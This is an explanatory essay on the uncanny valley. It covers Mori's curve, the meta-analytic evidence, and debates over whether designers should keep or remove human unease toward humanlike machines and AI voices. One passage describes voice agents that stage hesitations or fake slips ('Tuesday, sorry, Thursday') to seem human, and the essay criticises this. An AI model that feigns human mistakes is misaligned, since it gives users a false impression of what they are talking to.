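# Human unease toward humanlike machines, and whether design should remove it

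## What the unease is and how it is measured

Many people feel uneasy around robots, faces and voices that seem almost, but not quite, human. They describe them as eerie or creepy, and some want to back away. The Japanese robotics professor Masahiro Mori wrote about this reaction in 1970, and his idea is known in English as the "uncanny valley". Engineers have mostly treated the unease as a fault to remove, since a care robot that disturbs patients is of little use to them. Some philosophers and security researchers would rather keep at least part of it, arguing that people who feel uneasy may also be careful.

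The reaction is older than robots. Early in the eighteenth century, the playwright Chikamatsu Monzaemon told a friend about a court lady in love with a man she could only glimpse through bamboo blinds. She ordered a wooden statue of him. The man posed beside the figure while the carver copied his complexion, his pores and even the number of his teeth. When the lady came close to the statue, she immediately found it "vacant and eerie". Her feelings for the man cooled too, and she soon got rid of the statue. The translation is from *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley* (MacDorman, 2025).

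The statue could not have hurt her, but her unease was in a sense right that it was not her lover. If a better carver had found and fixed whatever was wrong with the figure, she would have been happier with it, and it is not obvious whether she would have lost anything. Humanlike machines raise the same question of whether anything useful is lost if design removes the unease.

### Mori's curve

Mori (1927–2025) taught at the Tokyo Institute of Technology and published his three-page essay in a Japanese journal owned by the oil company Esso. Hardly anyone noticed it for decades. According to MacDorman, the essay was prompted by the unsettling realism of new prosthetic hands and Mori's lifelong aversion to wax figures.

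In *The Uncanny Valley* (2012), the English version he authorised, Mori graphs an observer's affinity for a thing against its human likeness (how human it looks, sounds or behaves). In his graph, affinity first rises with likeness. An industrial robot, an arm with no face, is near the origin, and a toy robot with a head and limbs, which children grow attached to, is halfway up the first hill. Past the top of that hill, affinity falls below zero, into the valley, then climbs to a second, higher peak, where Mori put the healthy living person. He thought robots broke the pattern people expect, in which more of one thing brings more of another, as when pressing a car's accelerator harder makes it go faster.

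Mori's main example from the bottom of the uncanny valley is a prosthetic hand with wrinkles, veins and even fingerprints. It looks real at a glance, but someone who shakes it feels a cold, boneless grip, and their affinity gives way to eeriness. He supposed that movement makes every slope of the curve steeper. A metal gripper gains some affinity when it moves like a hand, while a false hand becomes eerier when its fingers flex. He also cites a robot from the 1970 world's fair in Osaka with 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face. Its designer had found that a smile depends on speed and turns creepy when slowed to half.

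Mori advised designers to aim for the curve's first peak, with moderate likeness and plenty of affinity, because those who aim for the second have to cross the valley and may never get out of it. He pointed out that spectacles look nothing like eyeballs and can still be charming. He wanted prosthetic hands designed in the same spirit, and offered as a model a wooden hand by a carver of Buddhas, which kept the colour of the wood and had no fingerprints. Both sides of the later dispute over removing the unease can cite Mori. His design advice treats it as a hazard to avoid, but near the end of the essay he guessed that it belongs to the human instinct for self-preservation and guards people against close-range dangers such as corpses and members of other species. He admitted that he had not thought this through.

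Two of Mori's words are hard to translate. *Bukimi*, which became "uncanny", literally means "bad feeling", and Robertson (2020), who read the Japanese original, prefers "valley of eerie feeling" in *No Place for Robots*. The art critic Jasia Reichardt used "uncanny valley" in a 1978 book, and the phrase stuck. It also led many authors to link Mori with Freud's essay on the uncanny, although Mori mentions neither Freud nor psychology. *Shinwakan*, the label on the vertical axis, is even harder to translate because it is an invented word. Translators have tried "familiarity", "likableness", "comfort level" and "affinity". MacDorman, one of the translators, suggested in Live Science's *Robotics' Uncanny Valley Gets New Translation* that it means something like the sense of being in another person's presence, and that people feel eeriness when that sense collapses.

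The word used to label the axis affects what researchers measure. A researcher who reads "familiarity" will ask whether a face seems familiar, and one who reads "affinity" will ask whether it seems likeable, but neither will be asking whether it seems creepy. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman point out in *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (2022) that "familiarity" makes no sense below zero, where the valley floor lies, because a completely novel thing already has none.

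The horizontal axis is not much better defined. Mori's graph places a theatre mask of an old man much closer to human than a mask of an emaciated ghost, though the old man's mask is more stylised. MacDorman concludes that Mori mixed how human an object looks with how human its subject is. Neither axis had fixed intervals, and Mori's simpler graph plotted only two objects, a toy robot and a theatre puppet, and left the valley between them empty. In a 2012 interview that Robertson quotes, Mori said he had meant the valley as advice to designers and never as a scientific statement.

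### What would count as a valley

Researchers have tested it as a scientific statement all the same, and it is harder to test than it looks.

Testing for a valley requires at least three levels of human likeness. If people find an android (a robot built to pass for a person) eerier than a real human, the result fits a valley, but it fits equally well a straight line on which things get less eerie as they get more human. Only a less human thing that people also find less eerie than the android can rule out the straight line. Observers also have to perceive the levels as different. *When a feature becomes a bug* (2026) used faces generated at five intended levels, from fully human to plainly robotic, and asked 100 people how certain they were that each showed a human or a robot. The five levels did not consistently differ from one another, so the study kept three. Ideally, different people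 rate likeness and eeriness, since someone who finds a face creepy may rate it as less human for that reason.

Studies need to ask about eeriness separately from likeability. Diel and colleagues give the example of the conductor in the animated film *The Polar Express*, played by Tom Hanks. A viewer can feel warmly towards him and still find the animation uncanny, but a likeability scale would measure only the warmth. Behaviour can also be a misleading measure of unease. In research that counted how often viewers cut an encounter short, boredom had a larger effect than being unnerved did.

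Affinity ratings must also fall and then recover as humanlikeness increases. A straight line, y = a + bx, cannot fit this pattern. The usual test adds squared and cubed terms, y = a + bx + cx² + dx³, which allow for two turning points, one at the first peak and one at the valley floor. But a cubic curve can also flatten out without dipping, so a significant cubic term does not prove there is a dip. Researchers must check that the curve actually turns down. Even a real dip may have a cause other than humanlikeness. For instance, blending a robot's photograph into a person's gives fine control over how humanlike each image looks, but it can leave ghostly smears that are eerie in themselves.

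### Two attempts to add up the evidence

Diel and colleagues set out to pool every published experiment that had tested for the effect. Their search in March 2021 found 98 studies that met their other criteria, 72 of which gave enough information to calculate an effect size. They used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the ratings are. After they removed two outliers, the remaining 247 effects gave a pooled *g* of 1.01, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.22. A *g* above 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

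The true figure is probably smaller. Small studies reported bigger effects than large ones, which often means that small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. When Diel and colleagues dropped the 66 least precise effects, the imbalance was no longer statistically significant and *g* fell to 0.68. They also had to leave out 26 studies with missing numbers, which probably inflated the estimate, because the numbers were missing mainly for non-significant results. However, the distribution of p-values looked like that of a real effect and showed no sign of selective reporting. The true value seems to be below 1 but well above zero.

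The effect was less than half as large for the descent into the valley, from the plainly artificial to the almost human (*g* = 0.64), as for the climb out, from the almost human to the human (*g* = 1.34). Mori's idea depends on the descent, since hardly anyone would be surprised that people prefer people to imitations of them. Diel and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the questionnaires. Warmth and likeability items detected the least on the descent, presumably because even a creepy android still seems more lifelike and less unfamiliar than a mechanical-looking robot, while negative items detected more. Their explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after the fact.

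A single pooled effect also cannot show the shape of a curve. This one averages over experiments that distorted faces, blended photographs, rendered characters at different levels of realism or compared existing robots with people, and nearly 99 per cent of the variation among the effects came from something other than sampling error. Of these methods, distorting faces gave the largest effect (1.46), but a face with its features in the wrong places is strange without being halfway between robot and human. Pictures of animals also produced the effect (*g* = 1.94, from four studies), so human likeness cannot be the full explanation. When Diel and colleagues kept only the three studies that compared existing robots, characters or people in standardised pictures, the effect was 0.82 and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

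In *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (2022), Mara, Appel and Gnambs set out to estimate the uncanny valley curve for actual robots, which participants had met in person or seen in photographs or video. To keep the measurements comparable, they included only studies that used two scales from the Godspeed questionnaire, a standard instrument in robotics, one for human likeness and one for likeability. They then fitted a cubic curve to the data from 49 studies, which covered 3,556 participants and 131 evaluations of robots.

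Liking rose with human likeness at first, then flattened out about three-quarters of the way along the scale without falling. This doesn't show that there is no valley, because there were almost no data where the valley should be. A third of the ratings concerned a single robot, NAO, a small plastic humanoid that nobody would mistake for a person. The median likeness score was 2.61 out of 5, and almost no average scores were above 3.5. Mara and colleagues say their data neither confirm nor reject the dip. Contrary to Mori's guess, movement made no difference to the shape of the curve, though only 19 of the results came from robots that stood still. The samples were small, with a median of 21 people, mostly students and university staff. The study also measured likeability, so it could have missed eeriness even if it was there.

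One meta-analysis reports strong effects but no curve, and the other reports a curve that stops short of the valley. Newer work has begun to fill the gap. MacDorman points to large-scale studies that reproduce the characteristic shape. In *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks* (2025), ratings of robots, androids and humans formed a U on liking, friendliness and anxiety. But participants generally rated the androids much closer to the robots than to the humans, so the drop from robots to androids was again smaller than the rise from androids to humans.

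This is less of a problem for deciding what to do about the unease than it may sound, because some near-human things do make people uneasy, and the effect is not small. The claim that how humanlike a thing is can, by itself, predict whether it will make people uneasy is weaker. Why certain things disturb people and others don't is a separate argument.

### Voices and minds

Many people now talk to machines they never see, such as AI agents on the telephone, but the evidence on voices is limited compared with the evidence on faces. In the pooled analysis by Diel and colleagues, distorted recordings of human voices produced the effect on their own, though more weakly than faces did. Experimenters have also paired synthetic voices with human figures and human voices with synthetic figures, but these mismatches had no significant effect when the results were pooled.

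Another extension of the uncanny valley goes beyond the senses. Stein and MacDorman, in *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits* (2024), describe an "uncanny valley of mind", an aversion to machines that seem to think, behave or feel too much as people do. In June 2022 a Google engineer claimed publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Its output had included statements about a fear of being switched off, which it compared to dying. The public was by turns fascinated and disturbed, a reaction that LaMDA's appearance cannot explain.

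The idea goes back to *Feeling robots and human zombies* (Gray and Wegner, 2012), which separated two capacities that people attribute to minds: agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. People expect a machine to have some agency but no experience. In one experiment, participants found a robot more unnerving when they could see its humanlike face than when they could see only its mechanical parts, and how much feeling they attributed to it accounted for the difference. In another, participants found a computer more unnerving when it was described as able to feel hunger and fear than when it was described as only able to act, although its appearance was the same.

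Later studies have mostly agreed, with one serious challenge. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) reviews a meta-regression which found that a machine's appearance often matters more than the feelings people attribute to it, and that written descriptions of a machine as able to feel lose nearly all their effect once participants can also see the machine. Attributed feeling could still cause unease where there is nothing to see, as with most chatbots.

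In an experiment by Jang and colleagues, 193 Korean students had a scripted session with an AI counsellor. The counsellor gave plain information, relayed a painful experience that someone else had told it about, or presented the painful experience and the feelings as its own. Half the students saw a picture of a faceless device, and half saw a photograph of a woman. With the device, intimacy ratings on a seven-point scale rose from 3.25 to 4.21 and then fell to 3.45 as the disclosures deepened. With the photograph, they kept rising, from 2.90 to 3.35 to 4.11. The rise and fall with the device resembles the near side of the uncanny valley, but the researchers did not ask the students whether they felt uneasy, so the pattern may have another explanation. The peak of 4.21 may also be unreliable, because it comes from the one group from which the researchers removed 21 of 52 participants, after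 a burst of responses arrived in a short time and looked unlike the rest.

### When a feeling is worth having

Whether to keep the unease depends partly on how well it signals danger. An *informative cue* occurs more often when a danger is present than when it is absent, as a sour smell does with spoiled milk. Someone who relies on smell may still pour away good milk because it smelled odd (a *false alarm*) or drink bad milk because it smelled fine (a *miss*).

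Suppose that sniffing detects 90 per cent of bad cartons and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good ones, and that in ordinary fridges 20 cartons in 1,000 are bad. Sniffing all 1,000 will flag 18 bad cartons and 49 good ones, so only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27 per cent, are correct. If the power has been off all night and half the cartons are bad, the same test will flag 450 bad cartons and 25 good ones, and about 95 per cent of the alarms will be correct. The difference comes entirely from the *base rate*, how common the danger was to begin with. A cue that is usually wrong can still be worth heeding, since wasting 49 good cartons may be better than having 18 bouts of food poisoning.

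With machines, the danger might be a cloned voice that imitates a relative and asks for money. A listener who feels something is off and hangs up on the real relative, who just had a bad line, has acted on a false alarm. A clone good enough to cause no unease produces a miss. Some false alarms are more serious and harm someone other than the person who feels uneasy. Mori's original graph, as Robertson notes, placed a physically disabled person in the valley, below the zero line, but the English translation leaves this out. If anyone does feel uneasy at the sight of such a person, the feeling is not a sign of danger, and the disabled person suffers for it.

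Anyone who wants to keep the unease as a safeguard therefore has to show three things. First, the unease must track something that matters, such as deception, so that it arises more often with machines that deserve suspicion than with harmless ones. Second, it must change people's behaviour for the better. It helps users if it leads them to check a machine's answers and sort the good from the bad, but those who reject every answer may end up worse off than if they had felt nothing. Third, there must be no simpler safeguard that works as well. A plain statement that the caller is an AI system might make the unease unnecessary, much as the date on a milk carton usually spares people from having to sniff the milk.

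## The case for keeping the unease

Mori advised designers to avoid causing unease because it would spoil their products. People who want to keep the unease worry about what a machine can do to users who feel entirely at ease with it. But they disagree about what to keep. Some want machines to continue to make people uncomfortable, while others want machines that nobody could mistake for a human, and would be happy if everyone liked those machines.

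### Discomfort by design

The most direct defence of the feeling is Claire Benn's *The Moral Uncanny Valley* (2025). Benn, a philosopher at Cambridge, extends Mori's idea from how robots look to how they behave. A machine falls into the moral uncanny valley when its conduct resembles human moral conduct somewhat, but not enough. For example, an automated customer-service agent might tell a widower how sorry it is for his loss and then, with the same warmth, offer him ten per cent off his next booking. Even if the agent has no face and an openly synthetic voice, he is unsettled because it seemed to care and then plainly didn't.

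Mori's remedy would carry over easily, since designers could build machines that behave less like moral beings. Benn does not recommend this, and the argument against it goes roughly as follows:

1. People who are too comfortable around machines make moral mistakes about them.
2. In particular, they credit machines with moral agency, moral patiency and responsibility that the machines do not have.
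3. A sense of the uncanny disturbs that comfort and so helps people avoid these mistakes.
4. Designers therefore have a reason to leave some of it in place, which Benn calls "discomfort by design".

The three mistakes cause different harms. A nurse who believes a triage program has moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong, may assume that it weighed a patient's interests and defer to it as she would to a conscientious colleague. Someone who mistakes a companion app for a *moral patient*, a being whose interests count for their own sake, may keep paying for it to avoid hurting it. Holding the machine responsible is probably the most harmful of the three, because the company that deployed it may then escape blame.

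It is less clear how often people make such mistakes. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 AI and non-AI entities. On average, they placed the AI systems' capacity to plan and act between that of inanimate objects and that of ants. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. If people believe this, there is little over-ascription to correct, at least of feelings. But an average can hide a minority who believe something very different. People may also act in ways their considered answers would not predict, as many have by apologising to a car they would rate as having no feelings.

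The third premise has a more awkward problem. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), a study of responses to robot abuse, found the strongest physiological anger when the victim was the robot that the researchers classed as uncanny. The study calls this an inverted uncanny valley. The researchers suggest that ambiguity may amplify people's moral concern when they can't tell whether they are watching something like violence against a person, cruelty to an animal or damage to property. If that holds generally, an eerie machine would attract more of the concern that Benn hopes discomfort will keep in check.

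I don't think the finding is decisive, because it concerns one robot's appearance, while Benn's argument is about behaviour, and because a person can be angry at cruelty without believing that its target suffers. Still, it is evidence against a point the argument needs. The discomfort would also do harm if it led people to disregard a machine whose interests counted.

### Unease as a moral sense

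In *Uncomfortably Close to Human* (2022), the philosopher Shelley Park argues that the unease is only superficially about machines. Park begins with how the robotics industry has handled Mori's problem. At first, companies changed the shape of their robots. Mitsubishi's Wakamaru moved on wheels and had yellow hands, and Jibo, an eleven-inch tabletop "family robot", had a touchscreen for a face. Later, companies turned to persuasion. The German Care-O-bot 3 could fetch and carry for older people but was stiff and unresponsive. Its successor holds out a red rose to a woman in the promotional video. Pepper, a cartoonish humanoid, came with an "emotion engine". Sales depend less on whether such a machine cares about its owner than on whether the owner believes it does, or is at least willing to play along.

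Park's main example comes from the television drama *Humans*, in which a white middle-class family buys Anita, a synthetic nanny and maid who looks like an Asian American woman. At her first family dinner, she laughs at a joke by the father, Joe, and the laugh gets stuck on repeat. Later Joe switches on her "adult" mode and has sex with her while she lies inert, a scene that Park describes as rape. Until then Anita has seemed creepy because of her blank stare, but now Joe seems creepy instead. In a footnote, Park adds what may be the best argument in the paper. If Anita's makers had programmed her to show pleasure, Joe and many viewers would have felt less uneasy, but the act would have been no more consensual.

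Park's second example is the advertising for the series. In 2015 a fake company, Persona Synthetics, offered two models of household android, a white woman called Sally and a Black man called Charlie, and put them up for auction on eBay. Half a million people visited the website. Some were horrified, but when one online poll asked readers if they would like one, 40 per cent of the answers were positive. Park is disturbed by the wish for a family member who gives care and needs nothing back, not even gratitude.

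Park argues that some of the unease about care robots is a half-conscious recognition of how people have extracted care from slaves, servants and women. She considers this recognition accurate and says the injustice continues today in the mines and warehouses behind products such as Alexa. Yet many people feel no unease, or feel it and carry on. Park concludes that the sense of the uncanny is "a moral capacity that should be honed rather than evaded", and that social justice may even depend partly on robots that "heighten rather than reduce" that sense.

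The first step is the weakest because it relies on psychoanalytic theory and on a drama whose makers set out to unsettle their audience. Richard Carrier, who reviewed the paper on his blog, is sympathetic to the general idea. He regards emotions as a fast, fallible kind of reasoning that people should question but not dismiss. He thinks little of Freud, but believes Park's claim could hold without Freud's theory, as a claim about people's discomfort with their own history.

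Carrier's main objection is that *Humans* combines two possible causes of the moral reaction, because Anita is both an eerie robot and a slave. The artificial people in *Blade Runner* are almost impossible to tell from humans, so they are not uncanny, yet their enslavement still disturbs viewers. Conversely, nobody would apply Park's argument to a vibrator, which is a machine for sexual use but has no mind to enslave. Slavery therefore seems to explain the moral reaction better than eeriness does. Carrier also points out that viewers end up sympathising with Anita and revolted by the people who use her, which is close to the reverse of what Mori described. He grants that the makers of *Humans* used the uncanny to teach a moral lesson, and that viewers can learn it.

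That falls far short of showing that real robots should be creepier. Owners can't learn who mined the lithium in a kitchen assistant's battery from finding the machine eerie. Park wants people to change themselves when something unnerves them, but the feeling alone won't make them do that. Joe arranges to send Anita back to the factory for deactivation and so, like Chikamatsu's court lady, gets rid of the thing that made him uneasy.

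Her footnote about Anita is stronger because it doesn't rely on Freud or a theory of the uncanny. Making a machine more pleasant can hide a wrong without correcting it. Park makes a similar point about Jibo, whose childlike charm suits its job but also distracts owners from the fact that it recognises their faces and builds profiles of them.

### Machines nobody could mistake for people

The remaining proposals are more practical, and none of them requires anyone to feel uneasy. Boris the Brave's blog essay *An Uncanny Moat* (2024) points out that studios can now create photorealistic people, but mostly give their fully animated films stylised characters, which tend to serve the story better. The essay recommends stylising AI chatbots too, making them "impossible to confuse with a real person". They could speak like a fusty butler, as C-3PO does in *Star Wars*, or have an autotuned burr in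 the voice.

The essay gives two reasons. The first is that companies that optimise chatbots for popularity will probably remove disagreement, independence and quirks, much as food scientists who optimise for taste often make food less healthy. People who get used to the resulting "junk personalities" may lose the patience and skill they need to deal with other people. The second is that people who depend on machines and treat them as friends will find it harder to judge them impartially, just when society has to decide whether AI systems are sentient and how to regulate them. Boris the Brave suspects that something like this happened to Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who declared LaMDA sentient.

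But Lemoine knew that LaMDA was software. So did many of the people who confided in ELIZA, a simple text program of the 1960s that the essay also mentions. If people can grow attached to something they know to be a machine, a butler's voice may not stop them. One reader of the essay argued that the huge eyes and tiny noses of anime characters can appeal to people more strongly than realistic faces do. Boris the Brave agreed, and thought the same was true of junk food. A stylised companion could then be more tempting than a realistic one. The essay's comparison of recognisable design to clear food labelling is fair, but people can still be tempted by food that is clearly labelled.

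The blogger Boris the Brave does not expect the idea to be hard to sell, because AI companies want reliable and compliant products more than humanlike ones, and applying it to a handful of mass-market systems would bring most of the benefit. Care-O-bot's red rose suggests that some companies have other priorities. In the comments, Boris calls the proposal a short-term fix.

Worries about realism extend to bodies. In *The Aesthetics of Humanoid Robot Design*, Litwack (2025) warns that androids such as Hanson Robotics' Sophia and those Hiroshi Ishiguro has built at Osaka University may encourage people's natural tendency to anthropomorphise, sometimes with bad results.

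Schneier on Security's *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, makes the most specific proposal, that all talking AIs and robots use a ring modulator, the device that gave the Daleks their voices in *Doctor Who* in the 1960s. Their premise is that people need to know whether they are talking to a person or to a machine with an agenda set by whoever controls it. In their view, labels can't provide this because synthetic speech takes too many forms, and a good signal has to work in any language and culture, and in clips as short as a second.

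A ring modulator multiplies one signal by another. Take a single component of a voice, a tone at 200 Hz (200 vibrations per second), and multiply it by a steady 50 Hz tone, known as the carrier. A standard trigonometric identity gives the result:

cos(2π·200t) × cos(2π·50t) = ½ cos(2π·150t) + ½ cos(2π·250t)

Two tones of half the strength replace the 200 Hz tone, one at the difference between the two frequencies (150 Hz) and one at their sum (250 Hz).

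Someone speaking at a pitch of 100 Hz also produces sound at 200 Hz, 300 Hz and so on, and listeners hear these evenly spaced multiples as one note. A 30 Hz carrier replaces each frequency with two others, one 30 Hz lower and one 30 Hz higher, which gives 70 and 130 Hz, 170 and 230 Hz, and so on. These are no longer multiples of any pitch at which a person could speak, so the voice sounds metallic. The words remain mostly intelligible because the frequencies that distinguish one vowel from another differ by hundreds of hertz, and a shift of 30 Hz is small by comparison.

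Schneier and Raghavan suggest a carrier between 30 and 80 Hz and an amplitude of at least 20 per cent. If that percentage is the share of the modulated signal in the mix, the formula becomes

output = voice × (1 − d + d cos(2πft)),

where f is the carrier frequency and d is the share. With f at 30 Hz and d at 0.2, the voice's level swings between 60 and 100 per cent thirty times a second. The 200 Hz component keeps 80 per cent of its strength and gains two faint companions, at 170 and 230 Hz, with 10 per cent each. The effect is cheap enough to add in real time. For their demonstrations, at 25 and 40 per cent, the two authors used a 50-line script that Anthropic's Claude had written.

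Several readers of Schneier's blog found the samples grating, and one with poor hearing could barely follow the strongest version. Others thought the samples sounded like a bad connection or a badly compressed audiobook rather than a robot. This complaint is serious because if the signal sounds like a bad connection, a real relative on a bad connection will sound like a machine. Different settings might solve the problem, but the essay leaves testing them to the industry.

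The obvious objection is that criminals will leave the modulator off. One reader compared the proposal to the "evil bit", an old internet joke in which attackers label their own malicious traffic. Schneier and Raghavan had already written, "We don't expect scammers to follow our proposal". They argue that the same is true of every security standard, that most synthetic speech will come from large companies' voice services, and that people will have to learn anyway that a familiar voice asking urgently for money may be a clone.

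The reply works for ordinary calls, but another reader worried that the rule would leave people more exposed to criminals, and simple arithmetic shows how it could. Suppose that 1,000 calls all sound human, and that 690 come from people, 300 from honest companies' machines and 10 from scammers with cloned voices. A listener has a 69 per cent chance of talking to a person. Once the honest companies add the modulator, 700 human-sounding calls remain, and nearly 99 per cent of them come from people. Listeners would have good reason to relax when they hear a natural voice, but the only machines still using one would belong to scammers. People would have to learn that the absence of the buzz does not show that a caller is safe.

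Medicine has produced the strangest version of the idea. Milford, Herger and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting xenomorphic patient-facing AIs*, argue that AI systems which deal directly with patients should look like aliens. They might have an abnormally large head, four arms, three eyes, no nose and scaly skin, and speak fluently in a voice that is clearly not human. ("Xenomorphic" means having a strange or alien form.)

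Milford and colleagues cite evidence that good relationships between doctors and patients improve health, but they argue against making a medical AI look like the most trustworthy doctor possible. They illustrate the approach they reject with a ChatGPT portrait of a smiling, brown-eyed "Prof. Dr Medical AI", which combines features that studies have linked to trust. Healing, as they understand it, restores a person's sense of wholeness, and only another human being, who also faces illness and death, can fully take part in that. A humanlike AI would therefore be a poor substitute for a doctor and might weaken the relationship it imitated. Patients also benefit from bonds with therapy dogs, horses and dolphins, and an alien-looking AI could offer a new relationship of that kind without competing with the doctor.

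Milford and colleagues report no experiment with such a machine. They acknowledge that a vulnerable patient might see a monster, that patients will attribute humanlike minds to the machine however it looks, and that some may still use it in place of a doctor. They expect the design to avoid the uncanny valley entirely, which seems too hopeful. Pictures of animals have also produced the uncanny effect, so abandoning the human form doesn't guarantee avoiding it. And if Stein and MacDorman are right about an uncanny valley of mind, a patient could get used to the three eyes and still be disturbed by how well the machine seemed to understand her.

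### Discomfort or recognisability

Milford and colleagues want patients to become fond of their aliens. Schneier and Raghavan insist that "An AI cannot be a friend", but they do not want to frighten anyone and expect listeners to learn to recognise the modulated voice quickly. The fusty robot butler in *An Uncanny Moat* would sit before the valley, around Mori's comfortable first peak, although the title suggests a wish to keep the valley. All three proposals are for *plainly artificial design*, which makes a machine easy to recognise as a machine, and only Benn and Park defend the discomfort itself.

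When it comes to a machine's appearance, preserving unease conflicts with preventing deception. Mori's prosthetic hand was eerie because people took it for a real one until they touched it. To preserve that feeling, designers would have to keep making things that look almost human, which are the things people are most likely to mistake for humans. Anyone mainly concerned about deception should therefore prefer the wooden hand.

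Making machines recognisable as machines is a good way to prevent deception, but it does less to prevent attachment. Lemoine's case suggests that people who know they are talking to a machine may still attribute too much of a mind to it, and Milford and colleagues concede that no design will stop patients from attributing minds to machines. Benn's discomfort may therefore still be useful if it limits attachment, though the anger at the abuse of the uncanny robot is a reason to doubt that it does. Park has a different concern. Jibo is clearly recognisable as a machine, and its harmless look is part of what she objects to. She says that the desire to buy a devoted helper is creepy "whether or not the product in question resembles a human", and giving the helper a robotic voice with a ring modulator would not change that desire.

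Neither aim does much to protect people's relationships with each other. A chatbot that is recognisably a machine can still be more agreeable company than a tired spouse. An unpleasant chatbot would probably draw fewer people away from their families, but it would also put off patients in places with no doctor, whom Milford and colleagues would like AI to help.

People learn a signal by meeting it often, so a robotic voice should become easier to recognise as it spreads, while discomfort may well fade with exposure. Milford and colleagues cite the suggestion that human perception will adjust as uncanny machines become common, and they count on a similar process to make their aliens acceptable. Designers who wanted to keep people uncomfortable might have to keep finding new ways to do so.

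The two aims are easier to combine in a machine's behaviour. Benn's valley concerns moral conduct, so a machine with a metallic voice and no face could still leave people uneasy about how it acts. If the widower's customer-service agent had such a voice, he would know immediately that it was a machine. He might still be disturbed when it moved from his wife's death to the discount, and its designers would still have to decide whether to make that shift less disturbing.

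## The case for designing the unease away

Most designers would fix an agent that went from discussing a widower's loss to offering him a discount, and would not think they were taking anything away from him. They think unease keeps people from using machines that could help them, and that it usually comes from a superficial flaw, such as a late smile, that doesn't affect whether the machine does its job. They also expect human features to make a machine easier to use, since people already know how to take turns in a conversation and follow someone's gaze.

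Companies have commercial reasons too. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI systems that imitate people, lists engagement and consumption among the motives for humanlike features, alongside comfort, familiarity and trust. A pleasant voice can serve all of these at once, so outsiders can't easily tell which of them shaped it.

Unease does the most harm to people with few alternatives. Someone who dislikes a shop's chatbot can ring the shop. But a man who can't get out of bed unaided may have only a robot to help him between his carer's two daily visits. If he can't bear to have it near him, he may go without a drink. A blind woman who banks and reads by ear may listen to synthetic speech for most of the day, so a voice that would only amuse a passenger on a station platform could wear her out.

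The case seems strongest for people who speak through a machine. Someone who has lost her voice to motor neurone disease may type sentences for a device to say aloud, and if listeners find the voice eerie, they back away from her. The ring modulator that Schneier and Raghavan propose for AI voices could make this worse, because listeners who had learned that a metallic voice means a machine might hang up on her. Their proposal doesn't cover her device, so it could still use a natural voice. But someone has to build that voice first, and the people working on it are trying to remove the unease.

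### Stylising and matching

The safest method is Mori's own, which is to stop at the first peak. The designer keeps the human features the job needs, perhaps eyes to show where the robot is attending, and simplifies them until nobody compares them with real ones. *Eroding the uncanny valley* (Barratt, 2021), a feature for the British Psychological Society, gives Pepper as an influential example. The robot has a blocky body, simplified eyes and a touchscreen on its chest.

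Stylising the body doesn't help much if the movement is realistic. Robots that open doors and cross rough ground increasingly copy animal movement. BigDog, a four-legged load carrier from Boston Dynamics, has no face, but videos of it disturbed many viewers. One, watching it get back on its feet, wrote that "it reacts too realistically for my comfort".

Designers who go beyond the first peak usually try to keep every part of the machine at the same level of realism. On a face, a smile has to show in the eyes as well as the mouth. The psychologist Stephanie Lay, whose work Barratt describes, made composite faces with one emotion in the eyes and another in the mouth. The faces participants found most unnerving had very happy mouths and angry or frightened eyes.

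Burcu Ayşen Ürgen of Bilkent University and her colleagues studied movement by filming a robot with and without its humanlike skin, as well as the person it was modeled on. They recorded viewers' brain activity and looked for the N400, a response about 400 milliseconds after something violates an expectation. The N400 was large when the robot with skin moved, but not when that robot kept still, or when the bare robot or the human made the same movements. A designer whose robot looks more human than it moves can therefore improve the motors or, much more cheaply, take off the skin. However, the N400 is a sign of surprise, and people can be surprised without feeling uneasy.

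The evidence for matching a voice to a body is weaker. In a 2011 experiment that Barratt recounts, 48 American students watched clips of a robot or a man speaking with either a human or a synthetic voice, and found the mismatched pairs eerier. Barratt advises designers to match the two. But when Diel and colleagues pooled studies of this kind, they found no significant effect from mismatches. Matching is probably still sensible, if only because it takes little effort.

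### Pauses, breaths and mistakes

A synthetic voice can also be too fluent. Designers can make it less fluent by putting breaths between phrases, varying the delay before an answer, adding an "um", or having the voice abandon a sentence and start again. In 2018, Google's Duplex, which telephoned restaurants to book tables, used "hmm" and "uh" partly to sound less fluent and partly to cover its processing time.

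Timing also matters in text. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues asked 1,100 people in ten countries what had made a chatbot seem human or not. About 32 per cent mentioned the flow of the conversation, 22 per cent mentioned the speed of the replies, and fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness.

Some of these additions are more misleading than others. A pause while the system is working gives the caller accurate information, much as a spinning icon does on a screen. But a voice agent that offers an appointment on "Tuesday, sorry, Thursday" may have had Thursday in its data all along. If so, its designers staged the mistake to make the caller feel she is talking to someone like herself. That might well remove her unease, but by giving her a false impression of how the machine works.

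### Sesame's attempt to cross the valley

Sesame, a company that makes voice companions, has openly tried to cross the uncanny valley. In *Crossing the uncanny valley of conversational voice*, Iribe and Kumar (2025) call their aim "voice presence", meaning speech that makes a conversation feel real and leaves the user feeling understood. They mostly criticize existing assistants for sounding flat. They argue that a voice with a single neutral tone loses its place in people's lives once the novelty has gone, and eventually becomes exhausting. This reaction is closer to boredom than to eeriness, but as noted earlier, boredom can do more to drive people away.

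Conventional text-to-speech software turns a written sentence into sound. The difficulty is that a person can say "you're early" with pleasure, alarm or reproach, and the words alone don't show which one fits. Sesame's Conversational Speech Model therefore takes in the conversation so far, as both text and sound, up to a limit of about two minutes. It then produces speech in frames of 80 milliseconds, roughly as follows:

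1. A large neural network, the backbone, reads the history and predicts the first of several codes for the next frame.
2. A much smaller network predicts the remaining codes. In this coding scheme, one code per frame carries mainly what is being said, and the rest carry acoustic detail such as the speaker's timbre.
3. The system turns the codes into sound and adds the new frame to the history, and the cycle begins again.

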